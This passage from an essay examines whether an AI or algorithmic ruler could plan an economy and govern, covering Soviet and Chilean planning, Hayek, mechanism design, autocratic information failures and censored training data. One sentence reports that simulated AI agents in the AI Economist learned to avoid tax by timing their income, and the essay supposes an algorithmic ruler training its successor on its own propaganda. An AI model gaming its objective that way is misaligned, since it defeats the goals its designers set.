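Politics stopped OGAS before this mattered. When the Politburo discussed it in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it. His ministry stood to lose influence to the statistical office that would have run the network. The Politburo approved more computer centres but no network to join them, and the ministries built their own systems, many of which could not exchange data. Glushkov was still campaigning for OGAS when he died in 1982, and it never calculated a national plan.

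Chile built a working system, but a much less ambitious one. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government, which was nationalising hundreds of firms, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. He designed Cybersyn, in which factories telexed a few figures, such as output, stocks of materials and absences, to Santiago. A mainframe there compared them with past trends and flagged unusual changes. The factory's own managers had a set time to deal with a problem before the system alerted anyone above them.

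Cybersyn's telex network proved most useful in October 1972, when lorry owners went on strike. It carried about 2,000 messages a day, and officials used it to find out where goods were short and which roads and lorries they could still use. By May 1973 about a quarter of the nationalised firms had joined Cybersyn to some extent, but the military coup that September ended the project. Cybersyn reported problems and left most decisions to people. It did not calculate how much every factory should make, although Mises Wire calls it a central planning machine, so we can learn little from it about whether a computer could plan an economy.

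### Planning only the taxes

A government can direct an economy without deciding how many stoves factories make. Shalizi gives the example of central banks, which set a few prices and leave the rest to the market. This takes much less calculation than a complete plan and is closer to what an algorithmic ruler in charge of taxes and spending would do.

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020, was an early attempt to let a machine learn such a policy. In a simple simulated world, four AI agents gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses. Some could build more profitably than others. Another AI system set their income tax, and they all learned by trial and error over many rounds. The researchers scored each tax system by multiplying a measure of equality by total income. The machine's taxes scored 16% higher than taxes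 based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The agents also learned to avoid tax by alternating between periods of high and low income.

Later researchers replaced the agents with language models. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues had as many as 100 models play workers, with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data, and asked each how much it would work under a given tax. Another language model proposed the tax rates and revised them based on the results. Its taxes also produced more total welfare than Saez's approach in the same simulation.

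Both experiments were limited more by their design than by computing power. The first had four agents and the second had models imitating workers, so neither can show how millions of real people would respond to a new tax. The researchers also chose the measure of success, and a different one might have produced quite different taxes.

### What faster computers cannot supply

Limited computing power is now mainly an argument against a planner that tries to find the best use of every product in every place. It is a weak argument against a planner that adds up the requirements of a chosen plan, divides the economy into sectors, or sets only taxes. Faster computers will probably weaken the argument further, but by Shalizi's formula, handling 1,000 times as much detail would require a computer about 30 billion times as fast.

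A faster computer would not settle what value the plan should put on each product, though. With 12 million products in 1,000 places, the planner needs 12 billion values, and no dictator or parliament could consider more than a tiny fraction of them. If citizens voted only on a summary, the ruler or its software would have to make the remaining political choices, as Sætra's machine would. If shops stayed open, the planner could base many of the values on what people buy, but this would bring back part of the market and give richer people more say.

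The calculation also covers only products and methods that somebody has already entered. However fast the computer, a perfect plan for the Soviet economy of 1983 would not have included smartphones. All the estimates depend on the entries being true, but a factory manager who expects a higher target next year has a reason to understate what his machines can do.

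## Can the knowledge that governing needs be gathered in one place?

Hayek had doubted since the 1930s that a planning office could collect the knowledge it needed, and *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) is the best-known argument that none ever could. Hayek accepts that if one mind had all the facts about a society's resources, methods and wants, finding the best plan would be a matter of pure logic. But he argues that no single mind ever has them, because they exist as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people.

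A committee of experts might hold most of a society's scientific knowledge. Hayek is concerned with another kind, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, one shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine or a stock of parts that could cover a shortage. Such facts can be as useful as a new technique, but they soon go out of date. They are also lost in statistics, because statisticians have to group together things that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concludes that a planner must leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

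That person knows little about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thinks prices supply the missing information. Suppose a tin mine floods and the price of tin rises by a fifth. Canners use thinner plating, and some manufacturers switch to aluminium, which raises its price a little. None of them needs to know about the flood. Thousands of people use less tin without anyone ordering them to or working out who should.

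Hayek admits that these adjustments are never perfect and work less well when prices are slow to change. The price of tin also leaves out the damage done when a mine poisons a river, unless the law makes the owner pay for it, and it reflects only the wants of people with money to spend. A planner with worse information than the market could still do better on such matters.

### Four obstacles

A central authority faces at least four problems that people often group together as "the knowledge problem", and some would be harder for a machine to solve than others.

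| The knowledge is | Example | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed | A shipper knows that a half-empty steamer sails tonight | Fast reports from very many people |
| Tacit | A cotton buyer can grade a tuft but cannot explain how | Recordings of skilled people at work, or instruments that replace them |
| Not yet created | Nobody knows whether people will want a new product | Somebody to make it and try to sell it |
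| Withheld | A factory manager conceals spare capacity | A reason for him to tell the truth, or a way to catch him |

Technology has done most to overcome the dispersion of knowledge. Large ships now broadcast their positions by radio, and shops record each sale as it happens. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, still think the task is impossible, because a planner would have to follow everyone's changing preferences in real time and predict how other AI systems would behave. The first standard is too high, since no market follows everyone's thoughts either. Their point about other AI systems is better, because if firms used AI to anticipate the planner, the facts would change in response to each plan.

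Tacit knowledge is easier to replace with measurement than it seemed when Asimov wrote about his cotton buyers. The US Department of Agriculture now grades cotton mostly with instruments that measure the length, strength and colour of the fibres, and nobody had to get the buyers to explain their skill to make this possible.

### When headquarters can copy what a manager knows

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI is weakening the assumption behind Hayek's conclusion. Their model has a headquarters and two managers, who might each run a café. The managers can put effort into things that no contract could fully specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Afterwards all three bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns her café could leave and still earn something, which strengthens her bargaining position and gives her more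 reason to make the effort. If headquarters owns the café, she would earn nothing by leaving.

The model divides the proceeds by a standard formula, the Shapley value. Each of the three receives what they would add on average if they arrived in random order. Half the time, a manager arrives before headquarters and can only work alone. One time in six, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager. One time in three, she arrives last, and then her effort is worth the same whoever owns the cafés.

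Which arrangement is better depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which a manager's effort rises in value when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of the value of her effort that she could obtain without headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, the manager's effort is worth λ/6 to her, leaving out the case in which she arrives last. If she owns her own, it is worth 1/6 + α/2. Her effort is therefore worth more to her under central ownership when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above that threshold central ownership produces more in total. If a manager could obtain a fifth of the value without headquarters, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60% to pass the threshold.

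Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption that nobody can transfer a manager's local knowledge. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager, the other café is useless. Central ownership then brings no gain from coordination at that stage of the bargaining, but the manager has still lost her fallback. Under this assumption, it is always better for the managers to own the cafés. If AI can copy what they know to headquarters, the earlier threshold applies again, and central ownership may be better.

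They describe three ways AI makes knowledge transferable. First, it can read old paper records. Second, it can learn skills from data on people at work, such as transcripts and eye movements. In an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, customer-support agents solved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant that had learned from past conversations, and the least experienced agents gained most. Third, AI can find patterns that no person on the spot knew, for example in card fraud.

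AI also lets headquarters deal with more information at once. With *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* of their cafés, central ownership does better if λ is greater than (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). With 100 cafés and α again equal to a fifth, coordination must make effort about 12 times as valuable if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, but only about 20% more valuable if it can handle all 100.

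Meeting these thresholds is enough for central ownership to win, but it can also win below them. The argument gives no reason to centralise cafés that gain nothing from coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect people on the spot to keep an advantage in rare cases with little data and in turbulent periods. Laws may require human decisions, and people may prefer them. AI could even spread knowledge outwards by giving an independent café the expertise of a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect sufficiently powerful AI to centralise decisions significantly.

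This is a serious answer to Hayek on dispersed and tacit knowledge, but much weaker support for a central planner. In the model, the managers and headquarters choose the ownership arrangement together, whereas an algorithmic ruler could take the cafés without the managers' agreement. The model also treats the value of the output as known, which for a café means that customers are paying market prices. Finally, it assumes that nobody lies. It explains why a manager would bother to learn her customers' tastes, but a manager who expected headquarters to copy her skills and then dismiss her might also show headquarters as little as possible.

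### Knowledge that nobody has yet

When Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, many people at the company doubted that anyone would buy a cassette player that could not record. No database could have shown whether they were right, because nobody had yet had the chance to buy such a player.

In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), Boettke and Candela rely mainly on this obstacle, arguing that faster computation cannot replace the process in which competing firms discover what people want and how to make it cheaply. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that this conclusion depends on technology more than its defenders admit. Austrian economists use "information" to mean what people can state independently of the market, while "knowledge" of the best production methods emerges from the market itself. A planner without markets lacks such knowledge by definition, but whether it could find equally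 good methods another way is an empirical question.

*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, objects more specifically that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots, learn from data that markets helped to produce. If a planner abolished those markets, its model would be trained on data from an economy that no longer existed. The planner would also lack new evidence of opportunity cost, the value of what people give up by using steel in one place and not another. The preprint holds that only competitive bidding reveals this value. But a planner could hold auctions for steel without giving up control of everything else. The preprint also analyses 127 AI companies and finds that dependence on a model supplier and frequent changes of strategy help predict which survive. All of them operated in market economies, so this finding cannot show how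 a planned economy would perform.

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, Martinelli claims that planning will remain impossible however good AI becomes. He calls a speed camera an active agent, because it acts without help, and a chess program a reactive one, because it also chooses how to reach a goal. Only a proactive agent creates new goals, which he thinks only individual humans can do. AI systems get their goals from developers, training data and users, and governments get theirs from their members. Without entrepreneurs, an economy would therefore have nobody to take it in a new direction.

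The obvious objection is that a future AI might set its own goals. Martinelli answers it in a footnote by assuming that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle. Readers who reject that assumption have little reason to accept his conclusion of impossibility. He also requires a planner to give each of a town's 1,000 people exactly the car they would have chosen in a free market, which is much more than governing tolerably would require.

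A better argument from undiscovered knowledge holds even if machines can be creative. An inventor rejected by one investor can try another, who may see something the first missed. An algorithmic ruler could pay for thousands of experiments, but it would choose them all by the same objective and might reject the same kind of idea every time. It could address this by setting up independent funds with different aims and letting them make their own mistakes, but that would mean giving up some central control.

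Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, draws on all four obstacles. He concedes that AI strengthens planning inside firms and governments, but denies that it can plan a whole economy, because "prediction is not discovery" and simulated prices do not come from real owners making profits and losses. This difference is real, but it does not by itself show that simulated prices would guide production badly. Zou also warns that people may not report truthfully and may manipulate the measures by which a planner judges them, a problem that better prediction would not remove.

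Daron Acemoglu's objection relies less on knowledge. Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, he called "AI socialism" only a superficial challenge to Hayek, since even a planner that could do everything a market does would hold dangerous power. He argues that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to take as much grain as possible, and five million people died. This argument concerns a ruler's aims, so it would apply even if all four obstacles disappeared. Acemoglu also infers from Hayek's remarks on statistics that a language model could not handle dispersed knowledge, but this inference is weak because language models learn from conversations and documents that no statistician has summarised. He is more worried that a few AI companies will centralise information within a market economy, and he wants regulation to prevent it.

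### Why a manager hides what his factory can do

Suppose a factory can make 120 tractors a year, but the planner thinks it can make only 100 and sets that as the target. The manager earns a bonus of 1,000 roubles for meeting the target, plus 20 roubles for each extra tractor. If he misses the target, he gets no bonus. The planner never lowers a target, and each year sets a new one two tractors above the most the factory has ever made.

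| | Manager makes all he can | Manager just meets each target |
|---|---|---|
| Output in year 1 | 120 | 100 |
| Bonus in year 1 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Target in year 2 | 122 | 102 |
| Bonuses over 11 years | 1,400 | 11,000 |
| Tractors over 11 years | Up to 1,320 | 1,210 |

If the manager shows in the first year what the factory can make, he faces an impossible target every year after that. If he hides it, he collects 11 bonuses before the target exceeds what the factory can make, and the country goes without 110 tractors. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and Soviet managers knew it well. The planner never learns that the factory could have made more, and its records show that the manager met every target for 11 years.

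A faster computer would not help, because the false figure is already in the data. A computer that learned more quickly from each year's output could make things worse by giving the manager more reason to hold back. Supporters of planning recognise this difficulty. *Problem with Technosocialism*, an excerpt from an article by Boettke and Candela, quotes two of them, Cockshott and Cottrell, as saying that planners need incentives "so that it will be in people's interest to supply accurate information".

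### What mechanism design shows

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired result and looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to produce it. In *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, Boettke, Candela and Truitt cite mechanism design and computing as reasons many intellectuals have begun to doubt Mises's critique again. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field and had studied under Hayek in London, called a set of rules incentive compatible if people do best for themselves by following them honestly.

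The planner can make the tractor bonus incentive compatible for a single year. It asks the manager to name his own target, then pays him 10 roubles for each tractor he promises and 5 for each one above the promise, but deducts 15 for each one he falls short. If he can make 120 tractors, he earns 1,200 roubles by promising 120, 1,100 by promising 100, and 1,150 by promising 130, so his best choice is to tell the truth. The Soviet Union introduced bonuses of this form in the 1970s.

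The planner must then avoid using what it has learned. If the manager expects that answering 120 will mean lower rates of pay next year, he will understate his capacity again. A machine with a fixed, published rule might keep a promise not to use the information more reliably than a minister who needs tractors. But nobody could enforce that promise against an algorithmic ruler that could rewrite the rule.

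In 1972 Hurwicz proved one limit on what any planner's rules can achieve in economies where a few people trade with each other. No procedure can guarantee an efficient result, leave everyone at least as well off as if they had not traded, and make honesty each person's best choice whatever the others do.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related theorem in 1983. One person owns something that another might buy, and each knows privately what it is worth to them. If the possible values overlap, so that neither can be sure a sale makes sense, no set of rules has all of these properties:

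- The sale takes place whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.
- Each person does best by being honest if the other is honest.
- Both take part willingly.
- Nobody outside has to pay a subsidy.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A sale would be worthwhile half the time, and the average gain would be about 16.7, counting the times without a sale as zero. Without a subsidy or compulsion, the best possible rules allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. That happens about 28% of the time and captures 84% of the possible gain. The rest is lost because each side has a reason to exaggerate.

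The theorem holds even for a mechanism that can carry out any calculation instantly, so more computing power does not get round it. It also does not favour markets over planners, because ordinary buyers and sellers face the same limit. The loss becomes very small, however, when many of them trade the same thing.

A ruler can get round this limit in a way that a market cannot, because it can compel people to take part. In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described a scheme that obtains honest answers and an efficient result without a subsidy. Each person pays or receives an amount based on how their answer is expected to affect the others. Some people would be better off staying out, so a ruler could use the scheme only if it could stop them leaving, which is the kind of power that worries critics of autocracy.

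Better data could also help. A planner could compare 10 factories with the same machines and investigate the one that reports the least. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that if what people know is closely enough related, a planner can in theory check their answers against each other and get the truth at almost no cost. In practice this can require very large fines for people who are merely unlucky, and it fails if the managers agree on a false answer.

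### Could surveillance replace honesty?

A ruler that could watch every machine and read every message would depend less on what managers chose to report. Sensors would catch a manager who hid finished tractors in a shed. Catching one who ran his machines slowly would be harder, because the sensors would measure what the factory made, not what it could have made. The ruler could order a week at full speed as a test, but might be unable to tell whether a breakdown that week was genuine.

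East Germany's security service, the Stasi, had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as its informers. AI would make such surveillance far cheaper, since software can transcribe and search calls without an officer listening to each one, but it would not necessarily reduce the effects on the people being watched. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch (2021) estimated that places where the Stasi had more informers had lower trust, lower incomes and fewer self-employed people long after reunification.

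Watching people can also stop them from creating knowledge. The management researcher Ethan Bernstein studied a very large mobile-phone factory in China, where workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them from managers, because explaining them took time and might cause trouble. In an experiment published in 2012, he put curtains round some of the production lines, and their output rose by 10 to 15%. The experiment covered one factory, and workers who trusted their managers might have behaved differently. But a ruler that watched everybody might get more accurate reports of what people were doing and also make them do it less well.

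### Forests, villages and votes

Governments need the same kinds of knowledge outside the economy. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that officials simplify what they govern so that they can count, tax and control it. In the 18th and 19th centuries, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of Norway spruce, which were easy to count and produced a lot of timber. The first generation of trees grew well on soil that the old forest had built up, but in places the second produced 20 to 30% less timber. The trees had depended on undergrowth and dead wood, which the foresters had recorded as worthless and cleared away.

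Scott makes a similar argument about Soviet collective farms and the planned villages into which Tanzania moved millions of people in the 1970s. He uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that such schemes ignore, like a farmer's sense of when to plant a particular field.

An AI system would not have to simplify as much as a forester with a ledger, because it could keep a separate record for every tree. But someone would still have to decide what to record, and the foresters had not known that dead wood mattered. Scott argues that the worst disasters required simplification, excessive confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. An algorithmic ruler could have much better maps than Tanzania's planners and still cause a disaster if the people it moved had no way to refuse.

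In *Democratic Reason* (2012), Hélène Landemore gives a reason to consult many people even when one adviser is better informed than any of them. People who see a problem differently tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. Suppose a tax will raise 100 million euros. Three copies of a good forecasting system each predict 110 million, so their average is off by 10 million. Three citizens predict 80, 95 and 122 million. Two of them are at least twice as far off as the system, but the average of all three predictions is 99 million.

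The citizens do well here only because their mistakes point in different directions. If a newspaper had misled all three in the same way, averaging would not have helped. Landemore also relies on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a diverse group can solve some problems better than a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion. A ruler could also consult several AI systems trained in different ways. This would help if the systems made different mistakes, but less if they had learned from much the same text.

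### Planning inside firms

Large companies already plan on a scale that would have impressed Lange. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig quote its co-founder, Debbi Fields, who said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating orders for each shop. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski cite such companies as evidence that planning on a very large scale works.

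Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the share of sales going to America's four largest retailers has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This fits their prediction that better information technology favours larger firms, but most of the change happened before modern AI, and mergers or cheap imports might explain part of it. They also mention an experiment in which Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The model made some comically bad decisions, and the shop didn't make a profit.

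In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using the market has its own costs. A café owner could hire a different waiter by contract every hour, but finding and bargaining with them would take too long, so she employs one and tells him what to do. As a firm grows, its managers make more mistakes and find it harder to put people and materials where they are most useful. The firm stops growing when organising one more task inside would cost as much as buying it from somebody else. Coase expected inventions that make it easier to manage at a distance, like the telephone, to produce larger firms. AI might also produce larger firms, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict, without making it most efficient for one firm to run a whole economy.

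Firms can also make Coase's comparison because there is a market outside them. Walmart can see what another haulage company would charge and decide whether to keep its own lorries. Its suppliers and staff can leave, and customers can shop elsewhere if it plans badly. A planner that had absorbed every haulage company in the country would have no domestic price to compare with its own costs. It could still look at prices abroad, as Soviet planners did, but Asimov's Machines ran the whole world, so they would have had no foreign prices to look at.

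## Would an algorithmic ruler find and correct its own mistakes?

A ruler that lacks some of the knowledge it needs will make mistakes. How much harm they do depends on how soon the ruler discovers them and whether it then corrects them. Autocrats have often been slow at both, partly because people are afraid to bring them bad news.

### The dictator's dilemma

*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) uses the emperor Nero to show that a dictator cannot know whether people worship him sincerely or because he demands it. Nero was prouder of his lyre playing than of anything else he did. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. The more a dictator frightens people, the less he learns about what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure.

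The economist Timur Kuran described the same problem from the subjects' side. He used the term preference falsification for misstating one's preferences in public out of fear of how others would react to the truth. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that this deceives other citizens as well as the ruler. A man who hates the regime sees his neighbours applaud and assumes he is alone. When a few people protest, others discover they are not alone, and a government that looked solid can fall within weeks.

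In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest. He expected cheers, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to work out when a ruler is in danger of misjudging his popularity. Suppose there is a 40% chance that he is popular, and that a popular ruler always draws a cheering crowd. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might draw one 10% of the time, so cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 87%. In a harsh regime, where an unpopular ruler draws one 90% of the time, he learns almost nothing from cheering, because it raises the chance only to 43%.

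He must then either pay to mobilise his security forces against a threat that may not exist, or gamble that the cheers are real. The opposition sees the same crowd and has the same doubts. In a mild regime it believes the cheers and leaves him alone, so he has no dilemma. In a very harsh one he mobilises anyway, because his forces are already in place and using them costs little. Mistakes like Ceauşescu's happen in the regimes in between. Repression therefore does not always make a ruler less secure, contrary to what Wintrobe's argument suggests, and a ruler can stay in power for decades while knowing very little about the country.

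### Famine and false harvests

The economist Amartya Sen has argued since the early 1980s that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. A government that faces elections has a strong reason to prevent starvation, and newspapers report hunger that officials would rather hide. India's last major famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. Harvests still failed at times after independence, but when drought struck Maharashtra in 1973, the state hired about five million people for public works and avoided a famine.

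Besides its press, India differs in many ways from countries that have had famines, so Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) compared 16 Indian states using data from 1958 to 1992. In a state with median newspaper circulation, a 10% fall in food production was associated with a 1% rise in government food distribution. In a state at the 75th percentile of circulation, the rise was about 2.3%. Sen himself points out that a free press does much less to reduce ordinary hunger than to prevent famine. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's normal death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths every eight years or so outnumbered those from China's great famine.

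That famine followed the Great Leap Forward, which Mao Zedong launched in 1958. Local officials competed to report record harvests from the new communes, and the government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain, almost twice the previous year's. Its statisticians later put the true figure at about 200 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state still took about 67 million and exported more than four million. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao that summer to criticise the exaggeration. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "rightists", which gave officials more reason to lie. Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

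The famine had another cause besides false reports. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that more people died in the rural areas that produced more food per person. They attribute this to a procurement system that could not adjust to the current harvest and took a larger share from productive areas. A computer with accurate weekly figures could have cut the quotas in time, but it would probably have raised them if it had relied on the figures officials were sending in 1958.

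### What satellites show about official figures

Autocracies have continued to exaggerate economic figures since Mao. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared official growth figures with satellite records of lights at night. Lights tend to brighten as an economy grows, and no statistics office can edit them. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported higher growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

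The difference remained when Martinez controlled for economic structure and level of development. In an earlier draft, he also found it was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have most reason to exaggerate. The estimate is an average, so it cannot show that any particular country exaggerated its growth. If the estimate is right, the studies of growth under autocrats and democrats by Jones and Olken, Easterly, and Acemoglu and colleagues may overstate growth under autocrats, because they relied on figures that governments supplied.

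A government can also mislead foreigners while knowing the truth itself. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank loans because he did not trust his province's output figures.

### Which of these failures would a machine share?

After the Soviet census of 1937 produced unwelcome results, the government executed the officials in charge of it. A machine would have no pride to protect and no need to feel threatened by a critic like Peng Dehuai. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose if he loses office, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones and makes worse decisions. A machine with no fear of losing office could appoint people who disagreed with it.

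An algorithmic ruler could also depend less on officials for information. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Molly Roberts tells Truex that a government could have a machine collect information instead of people who may have their own incentives. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* recommends satellites as a neutral check on official accounts. An algorithmic ruler with today's satellite images of crops would have had good reason to doubt the harvest reports of 1958.

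But even a ruler without pride can punish people for reporting bad news. If a machine replaced the managers of every district with poor results, a manager who reported a bad harvest would lose his job just as surely as under Mao. Managers can also under-report a good harvest if they expect it to bring a larger levy, like the factory manager who hides spare capacity. Both kinds of lie are responses to what the ruler does with the report, so even a calm and fair ruler can provoke them.

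People can also misuse the machine's own instruments. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities gave each resident a health code. A red code signalled a risk of infection and barred the holder from travelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, write that in 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A central computer that trusted those codes would have mistaken a banking scandal for an outbreak.

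Preference falsification would also persist. Dictatorships already run confidential opinion polls, and a machine could run them daily and promise anonymity. But its subjects would still have to believe that promise, which is difficult if the same machine decides on their jobs and pensions.

### Learning from censored data

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI is more likely to confirm an autocrat's errors than to correct them, though some writers expect it to help him learn what people want without letting them speak. A leader's beliefs influence which data his officials collect and what they have the system look for, so its results may reflect his prejudices and appear to be objective evidence for them. For instance, if police train software on past arrests, it will send them back to the groups they already suspect, and the new arrests will make the software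 seem accurate. This can also happen in a democracy, but there the people affected can protest, sue and publish their own figures.

Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to better evidence from the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a censored Chinese social network, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. He tested how well AI could learn to recognise sensitive posts. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, because people there had learned not to write what the censor was looking for. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was uncensored, improved accuracy significantly. In the abstract of *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang adds that accuracy falls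 as repression increases, especially in political crises, when people suddenly say things that were not in the system's training data.

This tests only censorship, which is one part of governing. Chinese models do very well in science and programming, and Jennifer Pan, whom Truex interviewed with Roberts, says that most of what the models do has nothing to do with politics. She also describes asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao, the program deleted all of it, including the opening times. It is not known how often political censorship spoils ordinary tasks like this. Yang's result also means that a repressive ruler can learn from freer countries, but a machine that governed the whole world would have none to learn from.

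Censored text also affects systems that no autocrat controls. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a widely used training dataset closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. After they trained a small open model further on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Across 37 countries, commercial models asked in the local language were also more favourable to the governments of countries with less media freedom, although this comparison cannot prove that state media were the cause.

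State media may make up a substantial share of the text available to train a model in some languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that they account for as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. An algorithmic ruler could fill the national media with announcements that its policies were popular and then train its successor on them, and the successor would learn those claims as fact.

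Anastasopoulos and Lian think that better technology cannot solve such problems. They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people to find ten real opponents. It catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, angering many who did not oppose the government. If officials raise the threshold to flag fewer innocent people, they miss real threats. In China this has led to sudden policy swings, as in December 2022, when the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions within weeks of nationwide protests.

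They conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible. That may be true, but their example proves less than they claim, because a system that was 99.999% accurate would flag only about ten innocent people. Their other argument is harder to answer. They point out that people change their behavior once they know what the system looks for, so it is always learning from past behavior.

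### One policy or ten regions

Even honest data show only what happened under the policy the ruler chose. Suppose a country has ten regions of equal size, each with 10% unemployment, and an unforeseen international boom is about to lower that by three percentage points everywhere. The ruler introduces training courses in all ten regions. The courses keep some people from taking jobs, so unemployment falls to 8% instead of 7%. The ruler's data show only the fall from 10% to 8%, so the courses appear to have worked.

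Now suppose the regions try different policies.

| Policy | Regions | Unemployment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 3 | 7% |
| Training courses | 3 | 8% |
| Wage subsidies | 2 | 6% |
| Help with finding work | 2 | 5% |

The three regions with no new policy show the effect of the boom, and the others show that training did harm. Average unemployment during the experiment is 6.7%, already lower than under the national policy. If every region then adopts job-search help, and it works equally well everywhere, unemployment falls to 5%. In a workforce of 10 million, that is 300,000 more people in work than under the training courses. A ruler that always imposed the policy it expected to be best would never find this out, however quickly it analysed the results.

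Real comparisons are less clear. If chance typically moves a region's unemployment rate by a point in either direction, a one-point gap between two regions with one policy and two with another could easily be chance. With 20 regions for each policy, chance would typically produce a gap of only about a third of a point. People also move between regions, and a country cannot try ten foreign policies at once.

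Autocracies can also experiment, as China did when it tested many of its market reforms in a few places first. Shaoda Wang and David Yang (2021) studied 633 Chinese policy experiments since 1980 and found that more than 80% took place in areas that were richer than average. Ambitious local politicians also put in extra resources that could not be matched across the country, and the central government did not fully allow for either problem. A machine could choose the places at random and correct its estimates, but local officials would still have reason to put extra resources into the experiments.

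### Forecasts that change what they predict

A government's forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt called this performative prediction and studied what happens when developers keep retraining a system on behaviour that its own predictions have changed.

Suppose 10% of shops would run out of rice without a forecast, and each percentage point of shortage that the ruler predicts makes people buy enough extra rice to empty another 0.5% of shops. If the ruler predicts 10%, then 15% run out. It raises its forecast to 15%, and 17.5% run out. The forecasts eventually settle at 20%, where they are exactly right but have doubled the shortage. If each predicted point emptied another 1.5% of shops instead, the forecasts would never settle, and the shortage would grow until every shop ran out.

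Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction rule stable if it is the best rule for the behaviour it brings about. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable rule when people react weakly enough, but a stable rule need not be a good one to live under. Human governments also have this problem, but it would be more serious for an algorithmic ruler because so many people would act on its forecasts and because it could make a forecast come true by changing policy.

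### Popper's case for small steps

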